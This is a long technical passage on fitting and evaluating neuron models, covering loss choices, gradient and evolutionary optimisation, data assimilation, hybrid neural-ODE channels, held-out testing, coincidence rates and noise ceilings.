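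The experiments used one task, one way of reading out the answer, and inputs that make the voltage jump instantly, which is harsher on leaky neurons than the gradual input currents that many models use. Other groups have trained leaky networks well with exact gradients, though often by modifying the loss or choosing the starting weights carefully. The networks were also trained to classify digits, not to match recordings, so their accuracy does not show that a quadratic equation would describe a real cell better than a leaky one. Switching to quadratic neurons because they are easier to train also changes the hypothesis about how the cell produces its spikes, and a researcher would need to test that hypothesis on the cell.

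## Choosing the loss and getting the optimiser to converge

Gradient descent only helps if a lower loss means a better model. The most obvious loss for a voltage trace is the squared difference between the simulated and recorded voltage at each moment, but lowering it often doesn't improve the model.

Suppose a cell fires one spike, idealised as a rectangular pulse 100 mV high and 1 ms long. A silent model has a squared error, summed over time, of 100² × 1 = 10,000. A model that fires an identical spike 3 ms late has twice that error, 20,000, because it misses the recorded spike and adds one where the recording is flat. The late spike scores better than silence only if it is less than half a millisecond late.

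The gradient makes matters worse. Moving the late spike from 3 ms to 2.9 ms changes nothing, because the two pulses still do not overlap. Reducing its height A does lower the error, which is 10,000 + A². Gradient descent therefore shrinks the spike instead of moving it, and the fit ends with a silent model. Real spikes have sloping sides, but the arithmetic is similar. For a spike of shape p(t) with E = ∫p(t)² dt, a copy shifted by s has an error of

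2E − 2 ∫ p(t) p(t − s) dt

while silence has an error of E. The shifted spike wins only if the integral, which measures the overlap, is more than half of E.

In *Diffusion Tempering Improves Parameter Estimation with Probabilistic Integrators for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Beck, Bosch and colleagues (2024) fitted six parameters of a Hodgkin-Huxley model by least squares from 100 starting points, and a very large share of the fits settled at a steady voltage instead of producing spikes. Even when a model fires, its squared error is a poor guide to how close its parameters are to the true ones. In *Accurately fitting biophysical neuron models to experimental voltage data enabled by meta-learning*, Ben-Shalom, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 versions of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with different conductances. They ranked the versions by voltage error and by distance from the true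 conductances, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.53 for one stimulus and 0.56 for another.

### Comparing summaries of the trace

One remedy is to compare summaries that do not depend on exact spike times. The number of spikes is a natural choice, but it changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. For its first test, the *Jaxley* team divided the trace into two time windows and used the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the voltage in each:

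L = ¼ Σ ( |μ_model − μ_data| / 8 + |σ_model − σ_data| / 4 )

The sum runs over the two windows, and the divisors put the means and standard deviations on similar scales. Shifting a spike within a window leaves this loss unchanged, but removing the spike raises it sharply. In a 50 ms window, adding one rectangular spike like the one described above to a flat trace raises the mean by 2 mV and the standard deviation from zero to 14 mV.

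The team used this loss to fit a cell from layer 5 of the cortex, with a realistic branching shape and 19 free parameters. The target recording was synthetic, produced by the same model with known parameters. Gradient descent took a median of nine steps over ten runs to find a trace that looked similar to the target. The team compared it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of parameter sets, discards the worst and produces new ones by mixing and randomly altering the rest. The genetic algorithm needed about as many rounds, but each round took ten simulations, so gradient descent used almost ten times fewer simulations. Gradient descent was also faster on an ordinary processor, despite the extra work of computing gradients. However, four summary numbers cannot determine 19 parameters, so this result shows how quickly gradient descent finds a plausible trace but provides little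 evidence about whether it finds the right conductances.

More specific summaries retain more information. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* describes fits to spikes recorded by electrodes outside the cell, where each spike has three peaks. The loss compares the heights of the peaks, the time between two of them and the spike's travel time from one electrode to the next. The time of a peak is normally not differentiable, because the highest sample can switch abruptly from one moment to another. The team replaced it with a weighted average of the sample times, with most of the weight on samples near the peak. In simulations of straight nerve fibres, gradient descent recovered the fibres' conductances, radius and position much better with these features than with the squared error of the waveform.

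The choice of summaries determines which errors the loss does not penalise. If the loss uses only the mean and standard deviation of each window, for instance, a model can fire at the wrong times within a window without penalty.

### Aligning spikes before comparing them

Dynamic time warping keeps the whole trace but allows its timing to stretch. It pairs the samples of one trace with those of the other, in order, allowing one sample to match several, and finds the pairing with the lowest total mismatch. If c(i, j) is the mismatch between sample i of the recording and sample j of the simulation, the lowest total up to that pair is

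D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) )

If a recording is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and a simulation is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, the simulated spike is two samples late. The pointwise squared error is 2, but a silent simulation would have an error of only 1. Warping can pair the two spikes and pair zeros with zeros, which reduces the error of the late spike to 0 and leaves the error of the silent simulation at 1.

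Warping without a penalty would ignore timing, so *Jaxley*'s mismatch is |x_i − y_j| + |i − j|, where x and y are the rescaled voltages and the second term penalises shifts in time. Dynamic time warping takes the minimum total mismatch over all alignments of the two traces, and this minimum has a kink wherever the best alignment changes. Soft dynamic time warping replaces it with the smooth function −γ log Σ exp(−D/γ), where D is the total mismatch of each alignment. This function approaches the true minimum as γ goes to zero. Comparing every sample in one trace with every sample in the other takes a lot of computation for long traces, so the team first reduced the traces to the maximum voltage in overlapping windows of 1.25 ms. This cuts the grid for 200 ms of data from 64 million pairs to about 71,000.

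They used this loss on real recordings of four cells from the public Allen Cell Types Database. Because real cells may not match the model's assumptions, the team fitted six more parameters, including the speeds of three channel types and the reversal potentials of sodium and potassium. Ten runs of ten steps each roughly matched the cells' firing rates but not their adaptation. The team then ran 1,000 fits in parallel for 50 steps each, using the first 200 ms of each recording. They chose among the results by simulating each one for 1,150 ms and comparing its spike count and the height and timing of its first two spikes with the recording.

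The best traces closely resembled the recordings. But a genetic algorithm did about as well with the same loss and final selection, using 1,000 new parameter sets in each of 50 rounds. Both methods evaluated the model about 50,000 times, and computing a gradient takes several times as long as running a simulation, so the genetic algorithm probably needed less computation. Using the same loss also restricted the genetic algorithm unnecessarily, since its loss could have included the spike count directly.

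Pointwise errors are sometimes good enough. In its largest single-cell fit, the *Jaxley* team gave every branch of the layer 5 cell its own conductances, 1,390 parameters in all, and used a synthetic recording of the voltage in every branch. The loss was the mean absolute voltage error between 1 and 5 ms, plus a small penalty for differences between neighbouring branches:

0.001 × Σ (g_branch − g_parent)²

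The recording is so short that spikes have little time to drift out of alignment, and measurements along the whole cell show where the voltage is wrong as well as when. Gradient descent reached a low loss within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's loss was still two orders of magnitude higher after 500. This is much stronger evidence for using gradients than the 19-parameter fit, although no one records from every branch of a cell with electrodes. The team suggests that voltage imaging could supply such data.

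### Stages, bounds and restarts

Timing errors build up over a recording. If a cell fires every 20 ms and the model every 21 ms, the first spike is 1 ms late but the tenth is 10 ms late, halfway between two recorded spikes. If the loss is computed over the full trace, the later spikes can outweigh the useful information in the first.

Fitting the trace in stages avoids this. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* describes a fit that starts with the resting period before the stimulus, then adds the first spike and finally the whole recording. By the time a late spike enters the loss, fitting the earlier ones has brought the firing rate close to the right value. The team introduced the stages to keep the fit from settling on a model that does not spike. The loss still fell in sudden drops, each occurring when a simulated spike aligned with a recorded one.

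The same team added the slope of the voltage to the loss:

L = mean (V_model − V_data)² + 0.01 × mean (dV_model/dt − dV_data/dt)²

Because C dV/dt is the sum of all the currents, a wrong slope means a wrong total current. The team says the slope term provides a gradient even when spikes are misaligned. But the term still compares traces point by point, and a late spike has its slopes in the wrong place, so it also favours a silent model over one that spikes late. That may be why the team combined it with stages.

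Parameters also need bounds, since a negative conductance has no physical meaning and can make the simulation fail. Instead of adjusting a parameter θ directly, one can adjust an unbounded number φ and set

θ = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−φ))

where l and u are the lower and upper bounds. Whatever φ is, θ stays between them. The formula also puts parameters with very different units on a common scale, because moving φ from 0 to 1 always takes θ from the middle of its range to 73 percent of the way up. The disadvantage is that θ hardly responds to φ near a bound, so a parameter that gets there early may stay there.

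Step sizes cause a similar problem, because gradients become very large wherever a small parameter change creates or removes a spike. *Jaxley* divides the gradient by its length raised to a power β between 0.8 and 0.99. With β at 0.99, a gradient a million times longer than usual produces a step only about 15 percent longer.

None of this guarantees that a run ends at the best fit, so researchers start many runs from different parameters. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 40 percent, five runs give a 92 percent chance. When p is 3 percent, it takes 99 runs to reach 95 percent, and when p is zero, more runs don't help. Researchers also need a loss that lets them identify the successful run afterwards.

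### Diffusion tempering

Starting points matter less if the loss has fewer dips where a run can get stuck. Beck and colleagues' diffusion tempering begins with a smooth version of the loss and gradually makes it more exact.

The smoothing comes from an unusual simulator. An ordinary solver returns one voltage curve for each set of parameters θ. A probabilistic solver returns a distribution over curves, centred near the solution of the equations, and a number κ, called the diffusion, sets how far the curves may stray from it. The likelihood of the data is an average over these curves:

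M(θ, κ) = ∫ P(data | y) p(y | θ, κ) dy

When κ is large, the curves can bend to pass through the data almost regardless of θ, so the likelihood changes slowly and has few dips. When κ is small, the curves must follow the equations, and maximising the likelihood is close to ordinary least squares. The method starts at κ = 10²⁰, optimises θ until the likelihood stops improving, divides κ by ten and continues from there. It repeats this until κ is 1, for a total of 21 stages.

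In an example with two unknown conductances, the runs moved towards a silent model in the first stages, because the recorded spikes were narrow and contributed few data points. As κ fell, a broad basin formed around the true conductances and the runs moved into it. The basin then narrowed into a sharp minimum.

Beck and colleagues compared tempering with least squares and with an earlier method that fits κ along with the parameters. They generated data from Hodgkin-Huxley models, started each method from 100 points, and counted a run as successful if its estimates came within 5 percent of the true parameters.

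| Compartments | Free parameters | Least squares | Fitted κ | Tempering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 72% | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% | 51% | 99% |
| 1 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0% | 50% | 88% |

The number of parameters alone does not predict how hard a model is to fit, since the two models with six parameters gave very different results. For the one on which every method failed, tempering still produced traces with more realistic spiking than least squares did.

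Tempering is reliable but takes many steps. On the three-parameter model it averaged 676 steps per run, or about 680 per success. Least squares took 224 steps per run but nearly 7,500 per success. The method with a fitted κ took only about 240 steps per success, so restarting it would have been faster than tempering. Stopping each tempering stage early cut the number of steps from 696 to 198 on the two-parameter model, with a 96 percent success rate. The solver's computation also grows with the cube of the number of state variables, which rules out large models for now. Beck and colleagues assumed that the size of the measurement noise was known, and they did not compare these methods with genetic algorithms.

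### Letting the recording steer the simulation

In all of these fits, the simulation runs on its own and the loss compares the result with the recording. Data assimilation, which weather forecasters use to combine models with measurements, instead uses the recording to keep correcting the simulation as it runs, so the simulation cannot drift half a cycle out of step.

Moye and Diekman explain two versions. The first is a Kalman filter, which moves through the recording one sample at a time. It predicts the next state from the equations and then corrects every state variable and parameter in proportion to the error in the voltage:

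x_new = x_predicted + K (V_recorded − V_predicted)

For each variable, the gain K is the covariance between that variable and the predicted voltage, divided by the variance of the predicted voltage, including measurement noise. If simulations with more potassium conductance tend to predict a lower voltage at this moment, and the recorded voltage is lower than predicted, the filter raises the potassium conductance. A recording of V alone can therefore correct the estimates of unmeasured gates. The filter treats each parameter as a state variable that changes only by small random amounts.

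The unscented Kalman filter estimates the covariances in a nonlinear model by simulating a small set of carefully spaced states. Moye and Diekman applied it to the Morris-Lecar model, a simpler relative of Hodgkin-Huxley with two state variables, and estimated eight parameters from 20 seconds of simulated voltage. This required 21 simulated states per step and took a few minutes on a laptop. The estimates came close to the true values even when the filter started from parameters that make the model begin firing in a qualitatively different way. However, they tried only three sets of starting parameters, and they warn that a worse guess could lead the filter to the wrong values or make it fail. The filter also has no natural way to impose bounds. In some runs the potassium gate left the range from 0 to 1 and the calculation broke down, which they could often prevent by resetting the gate to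 the nearest limit.

The second version, weak 4D-Var, considers the whole recording at once. It treats the state at every time step as unknown, along with the parameters, and minimises

½ Σ (V_recorded − V_k)² / R + ½ Σ Σ (x_{l,k+1} − f_l(x_k))² / Q_l

where k counts time steps and l counts state variables. The first term measures disagreement with the recording and the second measures violations of the model's equations. R and Q_l are the expected sizes of the two kinds of error. As Q_l approaches zero, the equations must hold exactly and the problem becomes an ordinary fit. One published variant therefore starts with little weight on the equations and increases it gradually, which is much the same idea as diffusion tempering.

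Weak 4D-Var avoids the drift in timing but makes the optimisation problem very large, with 4,010 unknowns for 2,001 time steps, two state variables and eight parameters. Some runs took more than two days until Moye and Diekman used automatic differentiation to supply exact first and second derivatives, which cut the time to a few minutes. The optimiser can still end in a local minimum. In one test with 100 random initial guesses for the potassium gate, 63 runs reached the best minimum found, 16 reached a second one, and the rest ended in three others that were worse still.

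Some forms of data assimilation do not need gradients. *A Self-Organizing State-Space-Model Approach for Parameter Estimation* (Vavoulis, Straub and colleagues, 2012) uses a particle filter, which runs many simulations side by side, each with its own state and parameters. At each step the filter weights every simulation by how probable it makes the recorded voltage, copies the likely ones and drops the unlikely ones. It then varies the surviving parameters slightly, as an evolutionary search would. The method needs no separate loss, because the assumed noise determines how much each voltage error matters. It needs sensible limits on the parameters, and Vavoulis and colleagues say their success with many parameters depended on those limits being informative.

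A model can follow a recording closely while it is being corrected with the data, but become inaccurate once the corrections stop. A fair test therefore has to run the fitted model without them.

### Replacing an unknown channel with a neural network

Every method so far assumes that the equations have the right form. If the formula for one channel is wrong, an optimiser can only compensate by distorting the others. The 2026 work on hybrid models instead replaces the uncertain part with a small neural network and keeps the rest of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

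For an unknown potassium channel, the current keeps its usual form g_K n⁴ (V − E_K), and the gate still follows

dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τ(V)

A network takes only the voltage as input and outputs the gate's steady-state value n∞ and time constant τ. Its last layer keeps n∞ between 0 and 1 and τ above zero. A differential equation with a network inside it is called a neural ODE. The network can produce almost any voltage dependence, but its outputs are still two curves that an experimenter could compare with voltage-clamp measurements. An unrestricted network might fit the voltage equally well without containing anything that corresponds to a gate.

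The team replaced the potassium channel in a simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with the network, which they trained on a single 50 ms voltage trace with a step current of 15 picoamperes (pA). The loss combined voltage and slope, and training went through the stages described above. The successful fits accurately recovered the gate's true values, which were never used in training. The two curves were also close to the true ones, except at extreme voltages that the cell rarely reached. The model reproduced the voltage for currents from 9 to 21 pA and for a stimulus twice as long as the training one.

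The team counted a run as converged if its root-mean-square voltage error was below 2 mV. Without noise, 85 percent of 20 runs converged. With noise, 75 percent converged at the lowest level, 80 percent at the next and 40 percent at the highest, which hid much of the voltage's movement below threshold. The first three rates differ by only one or two runs, so only the drop at the highest noise level is clear. When the team perturbed the known channels' parameters by about 5 percent instead of adding noise, half the runs converged. Most failed runs were again silent or produced only small spikes.

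Larger networks were easier to train. Networks with 8 units per layer almost never converged, while those with 64 or more converged in nearly every run without noise. The main experiment used 32 units per layer. Extra units help because they give gradient descent more directions in which the loss can fall. A standard formula for channel gates has far fewer parameters, and the team could not get it to converge in the same experiment because it was too sensitive to its starting values.

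The sodium channel was harder because it has two gates. The current depends only on the product m³h, so different pairs of gates can produce nearly the same current, and the recovered time constant for m was inaccurate in places. All these experiments used simulated cells, for which the team knew every other channel. In a real cell, the network would also fit the effects of any other mistakes in the model, and its curves could then look like a channel that does not exist.

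### Learning the objective

Researchers usually choose the features in a loss, and their weights, by judgement. Ben-Shalom and colleagues instead used simulations to choose the weights, in a method called CoMParE, aiming for a loss that falls steadily as the parameters approach their true values.

The method starts from a known set of parameters and generates thousands of variants, with each parameter between a hundredth and a hundred times its original value. It simulates all of them with many different input currents and measures how far each variant's features, such as spike height or time to the first spike, differ from those of the original. The loss is a weighted sum

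h = Σ w_ij g_ij

where g_ij is the difference in feature i under stimulus j. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to maximise the correlation between two rankings of the variants, one by h and one by distance from the original parameters.

For the three-conductance Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the new loss raised the correlation from about 0.55 with plain voltage error to 0.97 with 20 stimuli. For a detailed layer 5 cell with 24 parameters, it raised the correlation to 0.74, from 0.42 with twelve features that Allen Institute researchers had chosen by hand. Much of the gain came from the features, since weights learned for a single stimulus already reached 0.70. Fits with the new loss also ended nearer the true parameters, including for a second set of parameters that was not used to choose the weights.

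Ben-Shalom and colleagues then fitted models to ten real cells from the Allen database and compared the results with fits from the institute's own procedure. The new fits had smaller errors in the features, as expected, since the loss included them. They also had smaller errors in the raw voltage, which is better evidence of an improvement because the loss did not include it. The two sets of fits did not differ significantly in how firing rate depended on input current.

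Ben-Shalom and colleagues describe the new loss as more convex, meaning closer to a single bowl. On a two-dimensional slice through the parameters of the layer 5 model, the new loss and the hand-chosen loss both had 20 minima, but the new loss had 11 saddle points instead of 15, and its minima were shallower and closer to the best one. A search is therefore less likely to end far from the right answer, but it can still get stuck in a poor minimum.

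That search used an evolutionary algorithm, with populations of 5,000 over at least 40 rounds for each real cell. Gradient descent could not have used the same loss unchanged, because features such as spike counts have no useful derivative. Applying the procedure to smooth features would show whether a better-shaped loss helps gradient descent as much as it helps the evolutionary algorithm.

### When gradients beat gradient-free search

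Gradients have the clearest advantage when a model has many parameters. The 1,390-parameter cell shows this directly, and the more than a thousand weights in a hybrid model's network would be hard to find by random variation. This agrees with Jones and Kording's scaling argument. The advantage also depends on a loss that changes smoothly and a recording that is short or detailed enough for spikes to stay aligned.

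With a few dozen parameters and a real recording, gradient descent can lose its advantage over a genetic algorithm, as it did for the four Allen cells. A genetic algorithm needs no derivatives, so it can use spike counts and work with any simulator. It also explores many regions at once, which makes it less likely to end with a silent model. Often no single parameter set gives the best match to every feature researchers want to fit. A genetic algorithm can then keep a range of compromises, whereas gradient descent needs one loss with the weights fixed in advance. The two methods also work well together. Vavoulis and colleagues note that modellers often use an evolutionary search to find promising regions, then gradient descent to refine the result.

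The proposed description of the agent that adds up hints has only three unknowns: the decay λ and two thresholds. A researcher could fit these without gradients by trying every combination of 50 values for each, which would take 125,000 runs of a very simple model. If the researcher also has to fit the weighted sum that extracts the running total from 64 activations, or replaces the update rule with a small network because its form is unknown, the description has dozens or hundreds of parameters and gradient descent becomes the practical choice.

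## Judging the fit on recordings the model has not seen

A model with a low loss matches the recording used to fit it but may still fail on a new one. With enough adjustable constants, a model can reproduce accidents of a single recording, such as a spike that the cell would not have fired if the experimenter had repeated the stimulus. Neuroscientists therefore judge a fit on held-out data, which are recordings they use only for testing.

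Kobayashi, Tsubo and Shinomoto (2009), in *Made-to-order spiking neuron model equipped with a multi-timescale adaptive threshold*, give an example of extra constants making predictions worse. Their model is a leaky integrator with a moving threshold, which jumps whenever the model fires and then decays:

θ(t) = ω + Σ_k Σ_j α_j exp(−(t − t_k)/τ_j)

Here ω is the resting threshold, t_k are the times of earlier spikes, and each α_j is a jump that decays with time constant τ_j. Kobayashi and colleagues fitted several versions to 34 cells in slices of rat motor cortex and tested them on new currents. With time constants of 10 and 200 ms, the average score was 0.89, where 1 means the model predicts a recording as well as a repeat recording of the same cell does. Adding a third time constant of 50 ms lowered the score to 0.86. Setting the extra jump to zero turns the larger model into the smaller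 one, so the larger model's best possible fit to the training data cannot be worse. They attribute the drop to overfitting, though a difference this small could also arise if the optimiser searched the larger model less thoroughly.

### Keeping the test separate

Public competitions from 2007 to 2009 made held-out testing unusually strict, because entrants never saw the answers. In the 2009 round, described in Gerstner and Naud's *How good are neuron models* (2009), the organisers injected the same fluctuating current into a cell many times. They published the current and the cell's response for the first 38 seconds but only the current for the last 22, and entrants had to predict the spike times for those 22 seconds. One cell was a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, with 13 repetitions, and another was an inhibitory interneuron, with 9. Without recorded spikes for the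 test period, the models had to run freely and reset at their own spikes.

Withholding the responses isn't enough if the test stimulus is too similar to a training stimulus. In 2007 the organisers generated all the currents from the same sequence of random numbers, changing only the mean and the size of the fluctuations. One entry used no neuron model. For each test current, it copied the cell's spike times from the recording for a training current with a similar mean and variance. Jolivet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2008), in *A benchmark test for a quantitative assessment of simple neuron models*, report that this "carbon copy" scored 0.66, against 0.72 for the winning entry. On the three test currents that produced reliable spikes, it scored 0.84, as high as any of the neuron models. The organisers planned to use different random sequences in future.

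The Allen Institute, which recorded the public dataset used in several of the fits above, tested its models on separate data from the start. In *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018) fitted models to neurons' responses to one sample of random noise and tested them on responses to a second sample with the same statistics but a different random seed.

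Test data can also influence a model through the researcher's choices. Kobayashi and colleagues picked 10 and 200 ms because that pair had the highest average score on the test currents, so the 0.89 is slightly inflated. The effect is probably small because they had only seven combinations to choose from. It is safer to use a third set of data for such decisions. When the *Jaxley* team compared models of the retina, they set aside a quarter of the training data to decide when to stop training and measured performance on 512 other examples.

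### Counting coincident spikes

Squared voltage error is as misleading in a test as it is in a fit, so the competitions used the coincidence rate instead. It starts from the number of predicted spikes that fall within a short time Δ of a recorded spike, with each recorded spike allowed only one match. Some matches occur by luck, so the formula subtracts the number expected from a model that fires at random at the same average rate:

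N_chance = 2Δ N_data N_model / T

Γ = (N_coinc − N_chance) / (½ (1 − N_chance/N_data) (N_data + N_model))

N_data and N_model are the numbers of recorded and predicted spikes, N_coinc is the number of matches, and T is the length of the recording. Random firing scores 0 on average and a perfect prediction scores 1.

Suppose a cell fires six spikes in one second and a model also predicts six, three of which fall within 4 ms of a recorded spike. Then N_chance is 2 × 0.004 × 6 × 6 = 0.288, and

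Γ = (3 − 0.288) / (½ × 0.952 × 12) = 0.47

The correction has little effect here but would matter more at higher firing rates. If the cell and the model each fired 50 spikes in that second, about 20 would match by chance.

The result also depends on Δ. If the window is very narrow, ordinary jitter in spike timing eliminates the matches, and if it is very wide, a carefully fitted model scores no better than random firing. *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) reports that the choice of Δ makes little difference between roughly 2 and 15 ms. The organisers used 2 ms in 2007 and 2008 and 4 ms in 2009.

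Extra spikes lower the coincidence rate less than missing ones do. In the example, a model that predicts all six recorded spikes and adds three false ones scores 0.80, while a model that predicts only three spikes, all correct, scores 0.65. Jolivet and colleagues therefore recommend checking separately that the model's overall firing rate is close to the cell's.

### The noise ceiling

Whether 0.47 is a good score depends on how consistently the cell responds. When an experimenter repeats the same current, some spikes recur at the same time, others shift, and a few disappear. The average Γ between pairs of these recordings is the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could reach. If the ceiling is 0.8, the model in the example has predicted 0.47/0.8, or 59 percent, of what is predictable.

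The ceiling varies widely, even for one cell. It was 0.22, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.89 for the four test currents in 2007. Strong fluctuations in the current tend to trigger spikes at precise times, while under a nearly constant current the cell fires regularly but at different times on each repetition.

Dividing by a low ceiling can strongly affect the ranking. Before scaling, the carbon copy beat the 2007 winner by 0.54 to 0.49. The published averages imply that on the least reliable current, the winner scored about 0.16 and the carbon copy about 0.03. Dividing by 0.22 widened that gap from 0.13 to nearly 0.6, enough to reverse the overall order. A tester should therefore report the scores before and after scaling, and check whether leaving out the least reliable recordings changes the ranking.

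The noise ceiling isn't a strict upper limit either. Naud and Gerstner note that the scaled coincidence rate favors deterministic models, which produce the same spikes on every run. Suppose a stimulus gives a cell many separate opportunities to fire, and the cell fires at each with probability 0.8. Two recordings will both contain a spike at 64 percent of these opportunities, and each will contain one at 80 percent. Ignoring chance matches, the ceiling is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. A model that reproduced the cell's randomness exactly would also score 0.8, or 100 percent after scaling. A model that fired at every opportunity would be a less accurate description of the cell, but it would score higher because it would never miss a spike. It would match the cell at 80 percent of opportunities, with an average spike count of 90 percent, so its score would be 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, or 111 percent after scaling.

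Researchers can instead average the spikes over all repetitions and compare the resulting firing rate over time with the model's. This favours models with the right amount of variability, but a small number of repetitions can make the match look better than it is. *Improved Similarity Measures for Small Sets of Spike Trains* (2011) derives formulas for this bias and shows that improved measures can also be used to fit models. Having few repetitions also makes the ceiling uncertain. Thirteen recordings give 78 pairs to average, but Kobayashi and colleagues repeated each current only twice, which gives one pair. Scores above 100 percent can also occur when a researcher fits the model separately to each repetition, because the model can then follow slow changes in the cell during the experiment.

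### Simple baselines and the 2009 competition

After scaling the score, a tester compares it with a much simpler model's score on the same recordings. Naud and Gerstner report that the 2009 winner reached 76.2 percent on the pyramidal cell, although another passage in their chapter gives 71.6 percent. Gerstner and Naud report 59.6 percent for the winning entry, which appears to be the score before scaling. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire model could not exceed 38 percent on this task, so an easy test does not explain the winner's result.

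The winning entry used the moving threshold described above with three time constants, 10, 50 and 200 ms. Its author took the membrane time constant from the voltage recording and fixed the threshold's three time constants in advance. That left three free parameters, the sizes of the threshold jumps, which were few enough for an exhaustive search, and no other model in the competition had fewer.

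Most of the difference from the plain leaky model comes from the threshold, which supplies adaptation. In one regularly firing cell that Kobayashi and colleagues fitted with two time constants, each spike raised the threshold's 10 ms component by 37 mV and its 200 ms component by 2 mV. The fast component keeps the model from firing again immediately, but it shrinks to about 0.2 mV within 50 ms of a single spike. The slow component is still 1.6 mV at that point. If the cell keeps firing every 50 ms, the slow contributions from successive spikes add up to about 7 mV before each new spike, which makes firing harder during a sustained burst.

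Earlier rounds gave similar results. In 2008, when the organisers imitated synapses more closely by making the injected current depend on the cell's voltage, the top entry scored 91.4 percent and a standard leaky model scored 48.2 percent. Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues treat the top two entries as joint winners in *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (2008), because the runner-up's 89.9 percent was well within the margin of error. Both entries had a moving threshold, and models with adaptation or a moving threshold did consistently better than models without them.

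Simple models also did well outside the basic task. In 2009 a contest in which experimenters injected current at two places was won, with 83.8 percent, by a threshold model with two added equations for the dendrite, the branching part that receives most of the cell's inputs. Another threshold model predicted 90.5 percent of the spikes of a visual neuron recorded in a living animal, 11 percent better than the original published analysis. Gerstner and Naud concluded that simple models with adaptation "can predict all the predictable spikes". That is about right for the 2009 interneuron, where scaled scores were near 100 percent, but the models left roughly a quarter of the pyramidal cell's predictable spikes unexplained.

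No one submitted a detailed biophysical model before the 2009 deadline. One submitted late, fitted with the best optimisation methods then available, would have ranked third. This suggests that a well-fitted detailed model can compete, but that its extra detail gave no advantage on this task. Kobayashi and colleagues found a much larger gap, with averages of 0.51 for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, 0.66 for a leaky model and 0.89 for their own. But they fitted five of the Hodgkin-Huxley model's six free parameters to the slope of the voltage and only one to the spike times, so the comparison is partly between fitting methods.

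### Five models of mouse neurons

The competitions tested many models on a few cells, whereas Teeter and colleagues fitted up to five models to each of 645 neurons from the mouse visual cortex. They measured how much of the variation in spike timing each model explained at 10 ms resolution, then divided that by how well the cell's responses to repeats of the same stimulus explained one another. The last three columns give the median of this ratio in percent.

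| Level | Model | Cells | All cells | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 645 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| 2 | Level 1 with measured reset rules and a threshold that jumps after a spike | 254 | 67.7 | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| 3 | Level 1 with slow currents after each spike | 645 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 |
| 4 | Levels 2 and 3 combined | 254 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| 5 | Level 4 with a threshold that also depends on voltage | 253 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 74.8 |

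The levels cover different sets of cells, so the rise in the median from 70.2 to 77.6 percent is not the gain for a typical cell. Levels 2, 4 and 5 required an extra stimulus that only some of the neurons had received. If those cells were unusually easy or hard to predict, the medians would differ even if the models were equally good. The team also compared levels within the same cells and found that most of the differences were statistically significant, but the gaps between medians still do not measure average improvement. The team excluded any cell for which a model explained less than 20 percent of the variance on the training data, so the results leave out the worst failures.

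Level 2 did worse than level 1 despite having more mechanisms. Overfitting probably doesn't explain this, because the team measured the added mechanisms directly from the voltage and adjusted only one parameter, the baseline threshold, to match spike times. Level 2 reproduced the voltage between spikes better than levels 1 and 3. Its reset rules helped only when combined with the slow currents, probably because both were present in the real cell and each affected the measurements of the other. Improving one part of a model can therefore make its predictions worse if another part is missing.

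The same database contains biophysical models, which explained a median of 65.1 percent of the variance with passive dendrites and 69.3 percent with active channels in the dendrites. Both medians are slightly below the leaky model's, but the institute had fitted the biophysical models to other features of the recordings rather than spike times. They also cover fewer cells, 195 for the passive version and 107 for the active one.

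The leaky model's 70.2 percent is much higher than its 38 percent in the 2009 competition. Much of the difference could come from the coarser time resolution, the different measure and the choice of input. Teeter and colleagues point out that larger fluctuations in the input current make spikes easier to predict. A score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the score on another, so the baseline has to be tested on the same recordings as the model.

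### Baselines for a retina model

For a detailed model, the more informative baseline may be a flexible network with no biology in it. *Jaxley* models a ganglion cell in the mouse retina, one of the cells that send visual signals to the brain. The model includes a realistic branching shape and six kinds of ion channel for this cell, but treats the cells that feed into it much more simply. *Jaxley* trained several hundred parameters on about 15,000 pairs of a checkerboard image and a calcium measurement from somewhere on the cell's dendrites.

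On held-out images, the correlation between predicted and measured calcium averaged 0.25, which corresponds to about 6 percent of the variance. It was positive at 146 of the 147 recording sites and reached 0.51 at the best one. The team reports no noise ceiling, so it is hard to tell whether the model missed most of the signal or the recordings were mostly noise.

The team trained the retina model, a linear model and a perceptron (a simple feedforward neural network) on sets of 32 to 512 examples. The linear model and the perceptron both fitted the training data better than the retina model did. On new data, the retina model did better than the perceptron when examples were scarce, and the difference was statistically significant for sets of 32, 64 and 128. The evidence was weaker at 256, and there was no clear difference at 512. The built-in anatomy seems to have ruled out some of the patterns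 that the perceptron learned by mistake. This supports the anatomy as a useful constraint, but it doesn't confirm the six channels individually, because the team did not compare versions with different channels.

### Stimuli of a new kind

A model can pass all these tests and still fail when the input changes. Held-out noise with the same statistics as the training noise mostly produces the same range of voltages and firing rates. A harder test uses inputs that produce activity outside that range, as when the earlier hybrid models were tested at new current strengths.

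Kobayashi and colleagues did this for nine cells, using a current that depended on the cell's voltage. They fitted the models at two average strengths of excitatory input, 0.018 and 0.024 microsiemens, and tested them outside that range, at 0.012 and 0.030. The moving-threshold model scored 0.84, the leaky model 0.64 and the Hodgkin-Huxley model 0.52. These scores are close to those for ordinary held-out currents, so the moving-threshold model kept its advantage outside the fitted range.

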